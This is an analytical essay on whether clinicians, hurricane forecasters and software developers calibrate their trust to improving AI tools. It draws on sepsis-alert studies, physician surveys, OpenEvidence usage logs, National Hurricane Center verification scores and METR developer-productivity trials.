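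Hospitals can respond quickly when a problem is easy to see. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted a sepsis model's alerts before and after each hospital's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients who generated an alert on a given day rose from 9% three weeks before that case to 21% three weeks after it. The total number of alerts rose by 43%, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Nurses at the University of Michigan complained, and the hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, within about four weeks of admitting its first COVID-19 patient.

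The hospital was using the same model on a different mix of patients. The researchers did not measure whether the alerts had also become less accurate, so the hospital may have been responding only to the extra work. Nurses can see how many alerts they get in a shift much more easily than they can tell what share are right.

### What an unanswered alert means

*Alert fatigue* is the tendency to pay less attention to alerts when there are too many, especially if most are false. Yale New Haven Health seems to be an extreme case. AgileMD's *Sepsis Alliance Webinar Recap* (2024) reports that Epic's model sent over 140,000 sepsis alerts there in the first ten months of 2023 and that staff acknowledged only 13%. After Yale adopted a different warning tool, eCART, nurses completed the required assessment for more than 90% of patients with high scores. AgileMD sells eCART, so it has a financial interest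 in the comparison.

Staff may have responded more because they found eCART more accurate. About 40% of the patients it flags have sepsis, according to a Yale nurse practitioner whom AgileMD cites. But Yale also built the response into nurses' routine and tracked whether they completed it, so even a nurse who thought eCART was useless would have had good reason to fill in the form. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) attributes the 13% to alert fatigue and workload as much as to the model's failures.

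The way an alert is delivered can greatly affect whether clinicians acknowledge it. In *Comparison of methods of alert acknowledgement by critical care clinicians*, intensive care staff acknowledged 3% of the sepsis alerts in their records system, typically after more than four and a half hours. When researchers sent simulated alerts by text page, staff acknowledged 51%, typically within two minutes. Some may have replied because they knew about the study. Even so, a hospital could probably raise its acknowledgement rate several times over by changing how it delivers alerts, without changing what staff believe about the alerts' accuracy.

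Records of overridden alerts are just as ambiguous. A doctor who dismisses an alert may think the tool is unreliable, or may have examined the patient and found another cause for the symptoms. The doctor may also agree with the alert but have already started treatment. A doctor who confirms an alert may have suspected sepsis before it appeared, and would have confirmed it whatever they thought of the tool. To learn how much clinicians trust the tool, researchers would have to ask them how likely an alert is to be right, preferably before they see the patient.

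Acknowledging an alert does not necessarily change treatment. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* reviews a trial that turned on visible septic-shock alerts site by site in random order. Patients received the recommended early treatment in 39.0% of cases with the alerts and 38.9% without them. In another study in the review, an alert prompted a nurse and a physician to meet. Among patients whose scores were close to the alert threshold, the alert and meeting reduced escalations in care by about 10 percentage points.

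Sepsis alerts can speed up treatment. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a randomised trial in Thailand in which 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour when staff had an AI alert, compared with about 60% under usual care.

### The Johns Hopkins system

Clinicians responded to far more alerts from the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which Johns Hopkins developed with the company Bayesian Health. When TREWS flags a patient, a physician or other senior clinician can open a page showing its analysis and record whether they think the patient has sepsis. *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2021) covers its use at five hospitals from April 2018 to March 2020. The study team included a researcher affiliated with Bayesian Health.

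TREWS flagged 82% of the patients who were found on later review to have sepsis, while sending alerts for only 6.7% of all patients. Clinicians recorded an evaluation for 89% of the alerts, 73% within three hours. Reported response rates for other systems are typically 6% to 45%. But clinicians confirmed sepsis in only 38% of the cases they evaluated.

In the published counts, clinicians confirmed 71% of the evaluated alerts for patients who had sepsis by later review and about 25% of those for patients who did not, so they were not simply clicking through the page. Some of that 25% may have been reasonable judgments that the review criteria did not capture. Clinicians also dismissed nearly three in ten correct alerts, and were more likely to do so when the patient lacked key symptoms of sepsis or when the alert came during the evening or night. A tool can help most when the symptoms are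 not obvious, so clinicians may be rejecting its advice in some of the cases where they need it most.

Clinicians who had recently evaluated a TREWS alert were 22% more likely to evaluate the next one within three hours. Experience may have taught them that the alerts were useful, which would be the reverse of the hot stove effect, or people who liked such tools may have kept using this one. Clinicians were less likely to respond in time when there had been many alerts in the previous 24 hours. This is consistent with alert fatigue, but they may also have been busy.

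When clinicians confirmed a TREWS alert within three hours, patients with sepsis had antibiotics ordered 1.85 hours sooner than when clinicians dismissed the alert or did not evaluate it in time. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* cites a finding that prompt confirmation was associated with a death rate 3.3 percentage points lower, but notes that clinicians' responses were not randomised. A clinician who recognises an obvious case will both confirm the alert and order antibiotics quickly, so the figures probably exaggerate the effect of responding to the alert.

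Explanations for the high response rate differ. In Smith's *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts*, Kathleen Blake of the American Medical Association points out that TREWS shows users which factors triggered each alert. But the clinicians in Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, said that understanding the system's logic in an individual case would not change their decisions. They relied on what they had seen it do, on studies, and on endorsements from colleagues. The hospital had also set TREWS to send an alert only after a patient showed signs of organ dysfunction, so clinicians could check it at the bedside. This gave them something close to the immediate feedback that helped people in the laboratory experiments.

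#### Replacing a tool that staff disliked

The interviews also address the question MASAI left open. The researchers spoke to 20 physicians and nurses at a hospital where TREWS had replaced an older alert based on fixed rules. Staff remembered the old alert as often wrong and repetitive, which had kept them from trusting it, and one physician called it "irritating". All 20 thought TREWS was better. They had apparently learned this from using it, since most could not explain how the two differed technically, and some wrongly believed that TREWS also just checked whether measurements had passed fixed limits.

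So people sometimes accept a better tool even after a bad one. But everyone in the study used TREWS in their daily work, so the interviews would have missed anyone who had given up on sepsis alerts. The interviews also began after TREWS had been running for 6 to 11 months, depending on the ward, so they cannot show how long staff took to change their minds.

A failed alert can also affect the design of the next one. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* describes a hospital where clinicians had stopped engaging with an earlier alert because of its false positives. The developers of the new tool chose a threshold that would avoid alert fatigue. At that threshold, the tool found 76% of cases instead of the 80% they had aimed for, so some patients may have missed an early warning because of clinicians' experience with the old alert.

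The new tool at the TREWS hospital had its own page and training sessions, and the hospital switched off the old alert, so staff had several signs that something had changed. When a developer replaces only the model behind an alert, staff may be able to detect the change only from the alerts themselves.

### Epic's second version

Epic released a new sepsis model of this kind in 2022. It uses a more flexible statistical method, and hospitals can train it on their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 hospital encounters at four American health systems. The second version was better at every site, and two other studies of it found broadly similar accuracy:

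| Study | Version | Area under the curve | Sepsis cases found | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 Michigan validation | First | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Wong, Currey and colleagues | First | 0.65–0.84 | 60% | 7–14% |
| Wong, Currey and colleagues | Second | 0.82–0.92 | 60% | 13–26% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | Second | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |
| Dutta and colleagues | Second | 0.89 | 82% | 11.4% |

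The percentages in the last column depend on the alert threshold and on how common sepsis is at each hospital. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports 11.4%, which looks no better than the old Michigan figure, but at that threshold the model found 82% of cases, compared with 33% at Michigan. Hospitals can use a better model to reduce false alarms or to find more cases, and staff will have trouble noticing the improvement if their hospital uses it to find more cases.

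Counting results per patient also makes sepsis alerts look more reliable than they seem to the clinicians who receive them. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) found about 6 false alerts for every true one when they counted each hospital stay once. When they checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours of each prediction, they found 24 false alerts per true one. Hospitals often mute repeat alerts to reduce the burden, but an early false alert can then block a later correct one.

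The switch to the second version was a good opportunity to study trust. Staff at the four health systems had already been receiving alerts from the first version, and the hospitals changed nothing else about how the alerts worked. If staff had begun to answer more alerts, the better model would have been the most likely reason. But Wong, Currey and colleagues measured the model's accuracy and did not report how staff responded. In the other two studies, clinicians never saw the model's scores. We therefore know that the alerts improved, but not whether staff began to take them more seriously.

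Many hospitals had not switched to the second version. Epic told Dutta and colleagues that 125 healthcare organisations were using the first version in May 2025 and 78 were using the second, about two and a half years after the second was released. By August, 95 were using the second version and more than 100 still had the first. Staff who distrust the alerts at a hospital with the first version still have reason to, because it is the weaker model. Staff there may even rely on the alerts too much if they read about the second version and assume they have it.

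Published summaries can cause the opposite confusion. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports on a meta-analysis in which Epic's sepsis model had an average area under the curve of 0.65. Epic replied that the studies had mostly tested first-generation models.

### Why staff may not notice a better alert

Clinicians can miss a large improvement in alerts through chance alone. If 8.1% of alerts are correct, as in the two-hospital comparison, there is a 43% chance that the next ten are all false (0.919¹⁰). If a new version doubles the share of correct alerts to 16.2%, there is still a 17% chance (0.838¹⁰).

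| | 8.1% correct | 16.2% correct |
|---|---|---|
| False alerts for each correct one | 11 | 5 |
| Chance that ten alerts in a row are false | 43% | 17% |
| Chance of at most one correct alert in ten | 81% | 50% |
| Chance that 20 alerts in a row are false | 18% | 3% |

Half of the staff would therefore see at most one correct alert in their first ten from the improved version, as most of them would have with the old version. The calculation treats alerts as independent, but the same patient can set off several false alerts in a row, so long runs of false alerts are probably more common than the table shows.

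A nurse would need about 254 alerts from each version to tell the two apart with the confidence of a trial, by the sample-size formula used earlier. A nurse who gets five alerts a week and learns the outcome of every one would need about a year with the new version. One who opens only 13% of the alerts, as at Yale, and learns nothing from the others would need more than seven years.

The improvement could still change what the nurse should do. At 10 minutes per evaluation, finding one case now takes about 62 minutes instead of 123. If finding a case is worth 100 minutes of a nurse's time, the nurse was right to ignore the old alerts but would be wrong to ignore the new ones. A nurse who kept ignoring them would be showing lingering distrust, despite having judged the old version correctly and having had little chance to learn about the new one.

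The hospital can find out much more easily. Yale received about 460 Epic alerts a day in 2023, so it would have had 254 from a new version within a day, although it would then have had to wait for the diagnoses. A hospital that switches versions could measure the share of correct alerts and report it to some wards a few months before the others. It could ask staff on all the wards how likely the next alert is to be right and record how often they respond. If the reported figure changed both their estimates and their responses, distrust had been part of the problem. If it changed only their estimates, the hospital should look at workload and how the alerts reach staff.

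## Surveys and usage figures among doctors

Hospital staff get sepsis alerts whether or not they asked for them, while a doctor can usually decide alone whether to open a chatbot. American doctors have taken up AI very quickly since 2023, according to surveys and usage logs, but their stated opinions of it have changed much less.

### What American doctors report

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) is the third in a series. "Augmented intelligence" is the association's term for AI. In each survey, doctors selected from a list the uses of AI they had brought into their practice. Some of the earlier figures below come from the previous edition, *AMA Augmented Intelligence Research* (2025).

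| | August 2023 | November 2024 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors in the survey | 1,081 | 1,183 | 1,692 |
| Use AI for at least one listed purpose | 38% | 48% | 72% |
| Summaries of research and standards of care | 6% | 13% | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 14% | 20% | 30% |
| Billing codes, charts or visit notes | 13% | 21% | 28% |
| Help with diagnosis | 11% | 12% | 17% |
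| AI is an advantage in caring for patients | 65% | 69% | 76% |
| More excited than concerned | 30% | 35% | 37% |
| Equally excited and concerned | 41% | 40% | 40% |

The association's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026), reports use at 81%, including the 9% of doctors who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. Doctors could not answer "unsure" in 2023, so the fairest comparison is between 38% in 2023 and the 72% that remains after excluding the unsure group.

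Clerical tools explain part of the rise, but the fastest-growing use was research summaries, which tripled between 2024 and 2026. This category is hard to interpret because the survey's list of uses has no entry for treatment advice. A doctor who asks a chatbot which drug to give a patient with kidney disease would probably tick "research summaries", and so would one who reads AI digests of new papers.

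Doctors' use of AI to help with diagnosis grew slowly, and much less than they had predicted. In November 2024, 51% said they already used AI for diagnosis or expected to within a year. Fourteen months later, 17% were using it. The association may have asked the earlier question only of doctors who thought such tools relevant to their work. But even if it asked only the 54% who rated them clearly relevant, that 51% would be about 28% of all doctors, still well above 17%.

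Doctors who like AI may be more likely to answer a survey about it. If users were twice as likely to respond as non-users, the true share of users in 2026 would be about 56%, not 72%. If the bias was the same in 2024, that year's figure would fall from 48% to about 32%, so the level of use would be much lower in both years but the rise between them would be almost the same.

The association also changed its survey in 2026, counting partly completed questionnaires for the first time and lengthening the list of uses from 15 to 17. The tools changed even more, so a doctor who ticked "research summaries" in both 2023 and 2026 was probably describing very different software. In 2024, about four in ten doctors were not certain whether their practice used clinical AI.

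### British general practitioners

Reported use is lower among general practitioners (GPs) in the UK. The Nuffield Trust's *How are GPs using AI?* (2025) surveyed 2,108 GPs and found that 28% used AI tools in clinical practice. Of those users, 57% used AI for notes and 28%, or about 8% of all GPs surveyed, used it to support clinical decisions.

Growth in Britain may be slower too. Pulse's *AI adoption in UK general practice ‘unsupervised and fragmented’, finds study* reports on a different survey, in which 25% of GPs used generative AI in 2025, up from 20% in 2024. But the British and American totals are not directly comparable. The American survey ran later, included hospital specialists and showed doctors a long list of uses, including translation, which a doctor might not otherwise think of as AI.

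### What the chatbot logs show

Usage logs don't depend on doctors' memories or willingness to answer a survey. The most detailed ones come from OpenEvidence, a chatbot that answers clinicians' questions with citations to medical literature. Researchers published the first large study of its logs in *JAMA* in October 2026. According to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, OpenEvidence grew from 355 monthly users in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026.

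These totals include nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) lists 556,200 physicians among the 952,008 clinicians in the study. If physicians made up the same share of users in June, about 411,000 used OpenEvidence that month, or roughly four in ten American doctors. That is close to the 39% who reported using AI for research summaries in the American Medical Association's survey, although that category also covers other tools.

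The company's own figure is higher. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of studies published up to January 2026, cites the company's claim that about 400,000 American doctors consult the chatbot every day. That would require nearly every doctor who used OpenEvidence in a given month to use it daily. The monthly count is more believable, but it is not fully independent because three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence.

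Doximity, an online network for doctors, also reported high use in March 2026, with 74% of physicians using AI daily, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. That is more than the share who used AI at work at all in the American Medical Association's survey. Doctors who belong to an online network may well use more technology than others.

The logs also help explain the survey's "research summaries". About a third of physicians' questions to OpenEvidence were about treatment and management, and 14% were about diagnosis. Many doctors are therefore seeking treatment advice, which the survey cannot record.

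Depending on the specialty, between 35% and 88% of questions were outside the doctor's own field. The share was highest in emergency medicine, where patients arrive with every kind of condition. A French-language article, *OpenEvidence* (2026), warns that such questions increase the risk of automation bias, because doctors find the answers harder to check. But doctors' unaided answers are also less reliable outside their field, so good advice could help more there. The researchers did not measure whether the answers were right or what doctors did with them, so the logs don't show which effect is larger.

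The same article reports that 90% of users return from one month to the next, so they evidently find the chatbot useful. That doesn't show it is accurate, since Jones and colleagues found that people who get no feedback may not notice that an adviser is unreliable.

### Why chatbots spread faster than colonoscopy aids

During a colonoscopy, AI software can mark possible polyps on the video. The cardiologist Eric Topol counts 44 randomised trials of this software in *The Paradox of Medical AI Implementation*. Overall, doctors who used it found substantially more adenomas, polyps that can turn into cancer, than doctors who did not. Yet it has not become part of standard practice. Chatbots spread within about three years on much thinner evidence, and the systematic review found only eleven studies of OpenEvidence.

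Topol calls this a paradox and finds the same neglect of well-tested AI for mammograms, CT scans and photographs of the retina. He overstates the contrast when he says 72% of doctors use generative AI, because that figure, from the American Medical Association's survey, covers AI of any kind.

Chatbots spread among doctors before colonoscopy aids did, even though the aids have stronger evidence behind them. Chatbots are much easier to get. According to Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026), OpenEvidence is free because drug and device companies pay to advertise on it. Doctors sign up with the number the government issues to licensed providers. They can try one question between appointments and stop using it whenever they like.

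Doctors often bypass hospital IT departments to use AI, according to Stanford Medicine (2026). In the Nuffield Trust survey, 15% of GPs used tools they had found themselves.

A colonoscopy aid has to work with the clinic's video equipment, so one doctor usually can't adopt it alone. Many projects that need an organisation's support fail. The Digital Medicine Society's *From Benchmark to Bedside* (2026) estimates that about 60% of clinical AI pilots never reach sustained use, and attributes this to problems with workflow, data and trust as well as the models. Topol partly blames payment and poor coordination for the slow spread of retinal AI.

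The history of the older mammography software supports the payment explanation, since it suggests that American clinics install imaging software quickly when they have a financial reason to.

Slow adoption of colonoscopy aids may also be partly reasonable. Finding more polyps does not necessarily prevent more cancers, and each extra polyp takes time to examine or remove. Chatbots, by contrast, often save time. Topol accepts that many of their uses are an extension of web search, which doctors began using without waiting for randomised trials.

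The contrast is therefore weak evidence that doctors distrust colonoscopy aids or trust chatbots more. A fairer test would be to install the aids for free in some clinics and let each doctor switch them on or off. If most doctors left them off, cost and access could not be the main obstacles.

### Whether opinions followed performance

AI improved a great deal between the first and second American surveys, and again between the second and third. METR estimated in January 2026 that the length of software task AI can complete doubles every six and a half months. At that rate, it would have grown about fivefold in each interval. AI's medical performance may not have improved as much, but it would be surprising if it had not improved at all.

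Doctors' opinions changed little by comparison. The share who expected AI to help with diagnostic ability was 72% in both 2023 and 2024. The share who were more excited than concerned rose by 5 percentage points between the first two surveys and by 2 between the last two. The share who saw an advantage for patient care rose by 4 points and then by 7, although the association's earlier edition gives slightly lower figures for the first two years.

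The 7-point rise could have come entirely from the growth in use. If 85% of users and 55% of non-users saw an advantage in both 2024 and 2026, the overall share would have risen from 69% to 77% as use grew from 48% to 72% of doctors. Better performance may have attracted some of the new users, but free access and time-saving tools could have too.

These questions also do not measure trust in the AI's accuracy. A doctor may see an advantage in AI because it writes good notes, or worry about it because of patient privacy. In 2026, privacy was the only factor that more doctors expected AI to harm than help.

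Doctors can worry about AI's errors and still use it. In the Nuffield Trust survey, about 70% of GPs who used AI were concerned about clinical errors, compared with 83% of those who did not. Experience may have reassured the users, or the less worried GPs may have started first. People's reliance on AI can also change while their stated attitudes stay the same, as it did in the laboratory.

Doctors' choice of tool does not follow test results closely either. EMARKETER reports that three general-purpose models outperformed OpenEvidence and another specialist medical tool in a comparison by researchers at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system. Many doctors still use OpenEvidence. They may not know the results, or may prefer it for its citations and free access, which would be sensible if the difference in accuracy is small.

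The American Medical Association did not ask doctors how often they think AI is right, so its surveys cannot show whether doctors' trust matches AI's reliability. Sakamoto and colleagues did ask this in a small experiment with Japanese physicians.

A larger survey could follow 500 randomly chosen doctors through several versions of one chatbot. Researchers would choose 100 medical questions with known answers, perhaps about drug doses, and describe them to the doctors. Every six months, the researchers would run the questions through the current version and ask the doctors to estimate how many it would get right. If the estimates had a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error for their average would be about 2 points.

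If the chatbot's score rose from 80 to 92 while the doctors' average estimate rose from 70 to 73, the doctors would have recognised only a quarter of the improvement. Their average estimate would have gone from 10 points too low to 19 points too low. An average can hide large errors in both directions, so the researchers should also count how many doctors were far too optimistic and how many were far too pessimistic.

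Surveys should also ask when each doctor last used the chatbot and how many of its last ten answers the doctor checked. If only the doctors who had stopped using it underestimated the new version's reliability, a likely cause would be the hot stove effect, in which people avoid something after a bad experience and so don't learn that it has improved. If regular users underestimated it just as much, the cause would more likely be a lack of feedback or slow learning.

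## Weather forecasters and software developers as comparison cases

If doctors misjudge new AI versions mainly because they rarely learn how cases turn out, professionals with faster feedback should judge new versions more accurately. Hurricane forecasters find out within days where a storm went, and they compare their forecasts' accuracy with the models'. Software developers see within minutes whether a program runs, but they don't find out how long the work would have taken without AI.

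### How forecasters measure an error

Every six hours, the US National Hurricane Center forecasts each active storm's position and wind speed at eight times from 12 to 120 hours ahead. *Track error* is the distance between the forecast and actual positions of the storm's centre. Forecasters can see roughly how large the error is as soon as the forecast time arrives, and analysts determine the storm's exact path afterwards.

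Some storms are harder to predict than others, so the centre also calculates *skill*, the percentage by which a forecast beats a simple baseline. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season*, give the formula:

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error.

The baseline uses only the storm's current motion and the behaviour of past storms. For Atlantic forecasts three days ahead in 2025, its average error was 293.5 nautical miles. The centre's official forecast had an average error of 81.4 nautical miles, a skill of 72%. Google DeepMind's AI model had an average error of 66.5 nautical miles, a skill of 77%.

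These averages cover the same forecasts of the same storms, so no model gains by missing the hard ones. The table adds the Global Forecast System (GFS), the main American physics-based model:

| Average track error in 2025, nautical miles | Official forecast | DeepMind | GFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, 1 day ahead | 31.1 | 26.4 | 46.0 |
| Atlantic, 3 days | 81.4 | 66.5 | 128.6 |
| Atlantic, 5 days | 168.5 | 173.1 | 362.3 |
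| Eastern Pacific, 1 day | 27.3 | 27.5 | 30.0 |
| Eastern Pacific, 3 days | 52.6 | 45.3 | 78.2 |
| Eastern Pacific, 5 days | 111.9 | 87.3 | 159.1 |

Cangialosi and colleagues write that DeepMind "slightly outperformed" the official Atlantic forecast up to three days ahead. That seems to understate the difference, since DeepMind's three-day error was 18% smaller. DeepMind's wind speed forecasts were about as accurate as the official ones in the Atlantic and less accurate in the eastern Pacific.

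Scoring two models on the same storms makes differences between them much easier to detect. Suppose one model's error is 15 nautical miles smaller on average, and the difference between the two models' errors has a standard deviation of 45 nautical miles. About 71 independent forecasts would be enough to detect the advantage, compared with 434 verified cases per version in the earlier medical example. Measuring errors as distances also gives more information than marking each forecast right or wrong. But successive forecasts of one storm tend to share their errors, so the 103 three-day Atlantic forecasts in the comparison provide less evidence than 103 independent ones would.

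### How the centre came to use AI

In June 2025, the centre's director, Michael Brennan, said that it would start to "take in and evaluate" AI models that season (FOX Weather, *Bryan Norcross discusses how AI will become critical forecasting tool*). According to Dan Brown, the centre's operations chief, forecasters began using the models in operations later that month, and in 2026 the centre added DeepMind's model to some of its *consensus aids*, which combine the forecasts of several models (eNCA, *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, 2026, an AFP report).

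Forecasters tested the new tools before using them. The National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* describes 2024 and 2025 as a period of learning and "building trust" in the tools. Hogsett warns against judging a model by a single storm, a mistake that people with a high learning rate are prone to make.

The scores from 2026 favour DeepMind more strongly. In *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (WPLG Local 10, 2026), the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry covers the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to September 6. DeepMind's track forecasts were the best of any publicly available model and beat the official forecast by as much as 30% at five days. On wind speed, DeepMind roughly matched the official forecast, and one of the centre's consensus aids did best. Most of the year's evidence comes from the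 Pacific, because the Atlantic had only ten named storms and one hurricane all season, according to Commander's *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over* (2026).

### Why forecasters do not simply follow the best model

For two seasons, the centre would have had smaller track errors at most lead times if it had copied DeepMind's forecasts. A doctor with the same record would appear to under-rely on AI. But forecasters did not know in advance that DeepMind would be more accurate in 2025, and they had good reason to respect their own methods. Cangialosi and Martinez (2025) report in *Forecast Verification Report 2024 Hurricane Season* that the official Atlantic track forecasts set accuracy records at every lead time in 2024.

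Combining models also makes sense when their errors differ. If one model puts a storm 60 miles too far west and another puts it 40 miles too far east, their average is only 10 miles off, so even a weaker model can improve a forecast. One of the centre's consensus aids weights models by past performance and corrects their known biases, which automates part of the learning that a doctor has to do from memory.

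Forecasters also want forecasts to stay consistent from one run to the next, as well as have a low average error. Brown says that individual models can "wildly flip" between runs. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the smallest track errors overall, but its early forecasts jumped about. The official forecast moved east more steadily, and James Franklin, a former branch chief at the centre, thought it had settled on the right track sooner. WPLG Local 10 explains that the centre knowingly gives up some accuracy for consistency because officials cannot order and cancel an evacuation every six hours.

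Consistency may not explain the whole gap. After a full season of good scores, a five-day deficit of up to 30% could mean that forecasters still give DeepMind too little weight, or that the model improved again while they were adjusting to the previous version. We can't tell which from the scores alone, and nobody has published how much weight forecasters gave each model. Hogsett also says that the official forecast beats any individual model. This does not match the 2025 track scores, although it may hold over a longer period.

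Forecasters distinguish between tasks when they decide how far to trust a model. The European weather centre's AI model predicted storm tracks well in 2025, but its wind-speed forecasts were worse than the simple baseline. In August 2026 its developers introduced a correction that cut the wind-speed error by a factor of three in tests on the 2025 storms. The correction applies only to single forecasts, not to the sets of many forecasts that professionals prefer, so Lowry advised continued caution about those sets. A forecaster who heard only that the model had been fixed could easily have relied on the uncorrected forecasts.

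DeepMind's model also predicted the track of Hurricane Isaias better than its strength when the storm struck Florida in October 2026. Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, reports that the model predicted the landfall area correctly from the start, while conventional models initially pointed towards Louisiana. But the centre's own forecast of the storm's strength was better than the model's.

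Official hurricane forecasts have also stayed accurate when a familiar model got worse. By early November 2025, the GFS had its largest five-day Atlantic track errors in 20 years. The official forecast is usually less accurate when the GFS does badly, but that season it was more accurate than its five-year average, according to WPLG Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025). Forecasters may have noticed the decline and relied less on the GFS, or better models may have made up for it.

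Forecasters did not have to feel at ease with AI for this to happen. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, told Meszaros that not knowing why the model is right makes meteorologists "a little uncomfortable", but he still ranks the model among the best.

### What developers believed in early 2025

Developers had a much less useful record to learn from than weather forecasters did. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by METR that tested how well developers judged the time AI saved them. Time saved is related to the AI's reliability but is not the same thing.

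Between February and June 2025, 16 developers completed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They listed the tasks and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, models that are now far out of date.

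For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the average results were equivalent to:

| | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' prediction | 61 |
| Machine learning experts' prediction | 62 |
| Developers' prediction | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 80 |
| Measured time | 119 |

The margin of error for the measured time is 102 to 139 minutes. Weeks of experience changed the developers' estimate by only 4 minutes, although it differed from the measured time by about 40 minutes.

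The developers did notice bad code. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and other programmers usually reviewed the finished work. But they never saw the same task done both with and without AI. If about two-thirds of a developer's tasks take between 0.55 and 1.8 times the typical time, the developer would need roughly 190 tasks with AI and 190 without to detect a 19% slowdown from raw task times. Each person in the trial completed about 15 in total. This explains why experience did not correct the developers' belief, but not why they were so optimistic to begin with.

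### METR's later measurements

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why the trial did not give a clear answer. The original developers now took 18% less time with AI (margin of error 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more).

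The true benefit was probably larger, because many people no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had withheld some tasks because they might have to do them without it. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it easier to refuse. Developers who ran several AI agents at once had trouble saying how long each task took. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), tried to adjust for the missing tasks and people. It estimated a speed-up of about 20% under assumptions deliberately chosen to favour a large effect.

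Developers' reliance on AI had clearly grown within a year, but that doesn't show that their judgment had improved. One of the original participants hesitated to return because "I really like using AI!", and people can like a tool that doesn't save them time. The returning developers may also have become right because the tools improved, not because they changed their minds. They had believed AI saved them 20% of their time when it was slowing them down, and the later estimate of 18% is close to that belief. When a tool improves quickly, someone who relied on it too early can end up well calibrated without having learned anything.

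More recent self-reports are higher still. METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents gave lower estimates of how much more valuable their work had become, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of added value of any group. This may be because they knew about the first trial, in which case a published measurement corrected beliefs that daily use had not. Their work may instead suit AI less well.

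Another METR analysis used records of 5,305 coding sessions by seven of its staff in January 2026. An AI model estimated how long each task would have taken without AI help, and its estimates implied that the work would have taken 1.5 to 13 times as long. METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound, partly because people give AI tasks they would otherwise have skipped.

In the newest design, all participants use AI, and the comparison is between models. In METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make the same program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Comparing two versions on one task is much closer to how forecasters compare models, but a single task is weak evidence about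 the rest of a developer's work.

### Feedback in the three professions

| | Hurricane forecasters | Software developers | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before the outcome | Up to five days | Minutes for a failed test, longer for hidden faults | Minutes to years, and sometimes they never learn |
| Is every case scored? | Yes, for official forecasts of active storms | No, tests catch some errors but nobody scores the time saved | Rarely |
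| Are versions tracked? | Partly, since scores are kept by model | Often, since developers can choose the model | Often not |
| Is there a common scorecard? | Yes, track and wind-speed error | For models on test tasks, but not for developers' speed | No, trials use different cases and marking schemes |

How quickly feedback arrives seems to matter less than whether it shows what difference the AI made. Developers get some of the fastest feedback of any profession, yet those in the first trial were wrong even about whether AI helped or hurt. Doctors face the same problem with sepsis alerts. A doctor may soon learn that a flagged patient had sepsis, but not whether staff would have caught it as early without the alert.

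Complete scoring also protects forecasters from the hot stove effect. The National Hurricane Center can score a model that its forecasters ignored all season, so they can learn that it has improved. The center also publishes the errors of its individual official forecasts back to 1970, so outsiders can check its record.

Even forecasters have trouble tracking model versions. Lowry told Meszaros that modelers can update AI weather models within months or even weeks, whereas traditional models change once a year at best. If DeepMind replaced its model mid-season, that season's average would combine results from the old and new versions. Software developers can more easily see which model they are using, but they have no agreed way to measure its effect on their work. Shore (2026) points out in *Measuring AI's Impact on Delivery Speed* that features, bugs and estimates all vary too much to serve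 as a standard unit of work.

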